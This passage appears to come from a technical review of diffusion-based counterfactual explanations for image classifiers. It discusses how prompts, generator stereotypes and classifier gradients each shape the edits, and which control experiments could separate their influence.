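The optimisation can also find visual details that a short prompt does not specify. To visualise neurons in another ImageNet classifier, Augustin and colleagues asked a vision-language model to list the objects in the training photographs that most activated each neuron. For one neuron, the best prompt was "water", but two images generated from that prompt produced activations of only 0.02 and 2.12. After optimisation, two images reached 17.61 and 16.42, compared with 7.95 and 7.24 for the two training photographs shown. Other neurons responded to other kinds of water, which the prompt "water" does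 not distinguish. However, this search had more freedom than a search for a counterfactual because it did not have to preserve an existing photograph.

UVCE makes no name swap for misclassified photographs. In eight of nine such examples, the optimisation raised EVA02-L's confidence in the correct class from at most 0.25 to between 0.60 and 0.84. In the ninth, it reached only 0.30. When the same classifier guided five edits that did include a name swap, its confidence ended between 0.73 and 0.87. The optimisation can achieve nearly as much without the swap, at least when the photograph already contains something close to the target class.

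### Restoring parts of the original

Schrodi and colleagues put 64 by 64 regions of the original image back into LDCE's counterfactuals, and the results suggested that the visible changes had caused the classifier's prediction to change. But this test cannot show why those visible changes are in the image.

In the edit from a polar bear to a brown bear, for example, the name swap alone gave the classifier a confidence of 0.76, although the classifier had no influence on the edit. Restoring the white fur would presumably lower this number, so the test would mark the fur as important. It would do the same if the classifier's gradient had made the fur brown, because the test measures how the classifier responds to the finished image.

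The test can still identify some unnecessary additions. If the generator added a hat to a portrait and restoring that region hardly changes the classifier's output, the user can disregard the hat. The test works less well for features that are close together, such as forehead wrinkles and the hair above them, because each region covers a sixteenth of the picture.

Removing features one at a time can also miss features that are each sufficient for the classification. Suppose a classifier assigns "old" a probability of 0.10 for a portrait with neither wrinkles nor grey hair, 0.95 with wrinkles only, 0.94 with grey hair only, and 0.98 with both. Removing either feature from the portrait with both lowers the probability by at most 0.04, so neither seems important. Restoring regions in pairs would solve this problem but require many more runs of the classifier.

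The test also can't reveal a feature that the filter suppressed. In the barn example, the counterfactual keeps the original red barn, so restoring that part of the picture changes almost nothing.

### Stereotypes in edits of age and gender

Words that describe people can carry social stereotypes into the explanation. Schrodi and colleagues list social biases among the weaknesses of general-purpose generators and cite two studies from 2023. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues state their main finding in their title, *Easily accessible text-to-image generation amplifies demographic stereotypes at large scale*. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, analyses how diffusion models represent society. A newer generator may have different associations, so anyone who replaces Stable Diffusion 1.4 in one of these methods would need to measure the new model's associations.

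Suppose that 60 per cent of the photographs captioned "old person" show men, but the generator amplifies this imbalance and draws a man for 80 per cent of such prompts. An edit that makes a woman look older may then also make her face more masculine. If the target classifier ignores gender, a user who saw several such edits would wrongly suspect it of gender bias.

LDCE's prompt could shape the explanation even though it only filters the classifier's gradient. The gradient of a classifier that ignores gender may still contain noise, some of which makes a face more masculine and some more feminine. For faces, the filter removes only the parts of the gradient that point against the prompt. If the prompt favours masculine features, the filter removes more of the feminine changes and leaves a small but consistent push towards masculine features.

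The same mechanism can hide a real bias. Suppose a classifier treats masculine features as evidence that a person is young. Its gradient towards "old" would make faces more feminine, but the filter would tend to remove those changes. LDCE is therefore more likely to show biases that match the generator's stereotypes than biases that contradict them. When it shows a matching bias, the images alone don't reveal whether the classifier shares the stereotype. This is why the glasses that LDCE added to older faces needed a separate test.

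In UVCE, the user can name the gender in both captions. One of the published edits replaces "old man" with "young boy", which keeps the gender but describes a child instead of a younger man. The wording can thus make the edit larger than a change of age class requires.

Before explaining a classifier, a user can measure which attributes the diffusion model associates with each prompt. For example, the user could generate a few hundred portraits from "a photo of an old person" and as many from "a photo of a young person", then count how many in each set show men, glasses or any other attribute. If an attribute is much more common in one set than in the other, its appearance in a counterfactual is weak evidence about the classifier.

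### How to separate the text from the classifier

Several comparisons could show how much of an edit comes from the text:

| Comparison | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different classifier | Whether the edit depends on the classifier | UVCE with four classifiers |
| Same prompt, classifier with random weights | What the method draws from meaningless guidance | DVCE, which uses no prompt |
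| Same classifier, neutral or wrong prompt | Whether the edit follows the words | LDCE without its filter, approximately |
| Prompt without a classifier | What the text produces alone | UVCE before optimisation |

The papers that introduced LDCE and DiG-IN include neither a classifier with random weights nor a deliberately wrong prompt. DiG-IN comes closest to a proper control by guiding edits of the same photographs with four classifiers. Augustin and colleagues also report how confident each classifier was in the images made for the others. These are the results for a custard apple turned into a jackfruit:

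| Classifier that guided the edit | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L | ConvNeXt-V2-H | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-H | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| EVA02-L | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

In 50 of 60 tests across all five photographs, a classifier's confidence in the target class was above 0.5 on an image edited under another classifier's guidance. This could mean that the classifiers use similar features, or that the class name produced an object that any good classifier would recognise.

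The guiding classifier still had a measurable effect on the edit. In 19 of 20 cases, a classifier was at least as confident in the image made for it as in any of the other three. If the guiding classifier had no effect, this should happen only about a quarter of the time. But part of the effect could come from adversarial perturbations. No other classifier was confident in the jackfruit image made for EVA02-L, so the image may show a feature that only EVA02-L uses or contain an adversarial pattern that affects only EVA02-L.

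A classifier with random weights would be a stricter test for LDCE and UVCE. Its gradient contains no information about Jersey cows, so if the method still produces one, the cow must come from the text and the generator. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* used a random target classifier to show how strongly the robust classifier affects DVCE. LDCE may have a similar weakness, because even random gradients partly align with the prompt after filtering.

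This control works differently for TIME and DiffEx. A random classifier would sort TIME's training images almost arbitrarily, or perhaps by brightness, so the learned words would hardly describe the real classes. TIME could therefore pass the test even if it couldn't distinguish two accurate classifiers. Words learned from the dataset's own labels would be a better control. In DiffEx, a random classifier would show how large an attribute's influence can be by chance.

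One could test the prompt's influence in LDCE by keeping "Jersey" as the classifier's target but using the prompt "a photo of a Highland cow". Long, shaggy hair in the result would suggest that it came from the prompt, and a blue barn would suggest the classifier as the source. A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a cow" would also be useful. An empty prompt would not work because the two predictions that the filter compares would be identical, leaving no direction to measure an angle against.

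Schrodi and colleagues also ran LDCE-txt without the filter, which comes close to removing the prompt because the text then affects only the strength of the guidance, through the length of one of the denoiser's predictions. A feature that appears both with and without the filter probably doesn't depend on the wording. However, the unfiltered images are blurrier and more likely to contain adversarial perturbations, so the absence of a recognisable feature in them is only weak evidence that the feature depends on the wording.

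Removing the classifier is less informative for LDCE, because the prompt then has no classifier gradient to filter. The result shows only what the denoiser produces while the distance term keeps the image close to the original. For UVCE, the same control is the image after the name swap. Another option is to explain the classifier with a method that uses no text, such as the one in *FiRe*. A feature in the resulting images cannot come from a prompt, though it could reflect a correlation in the generator's training data.

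The results need to be counted over many images, since a few striking examples can mislead. Suppose LDCE adds glasses to 40 of 100 faces when it makes them "old", and to 30 of 100 when the classifier has random weights. The classifier would then account for about ten of the 40 cases. If the two sets of edits were independent, the standard error of this difference would be nearly seven percentage points, so the ten could be due to chance.

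Running a real edit and three controls with five seeds each would require 20 edits per photograph. At LDCE-txt's measured speed of 39 seconds per edit, this would take 13 minutes per photograph, or about 22 hours for 100 photographs on one graphics card.
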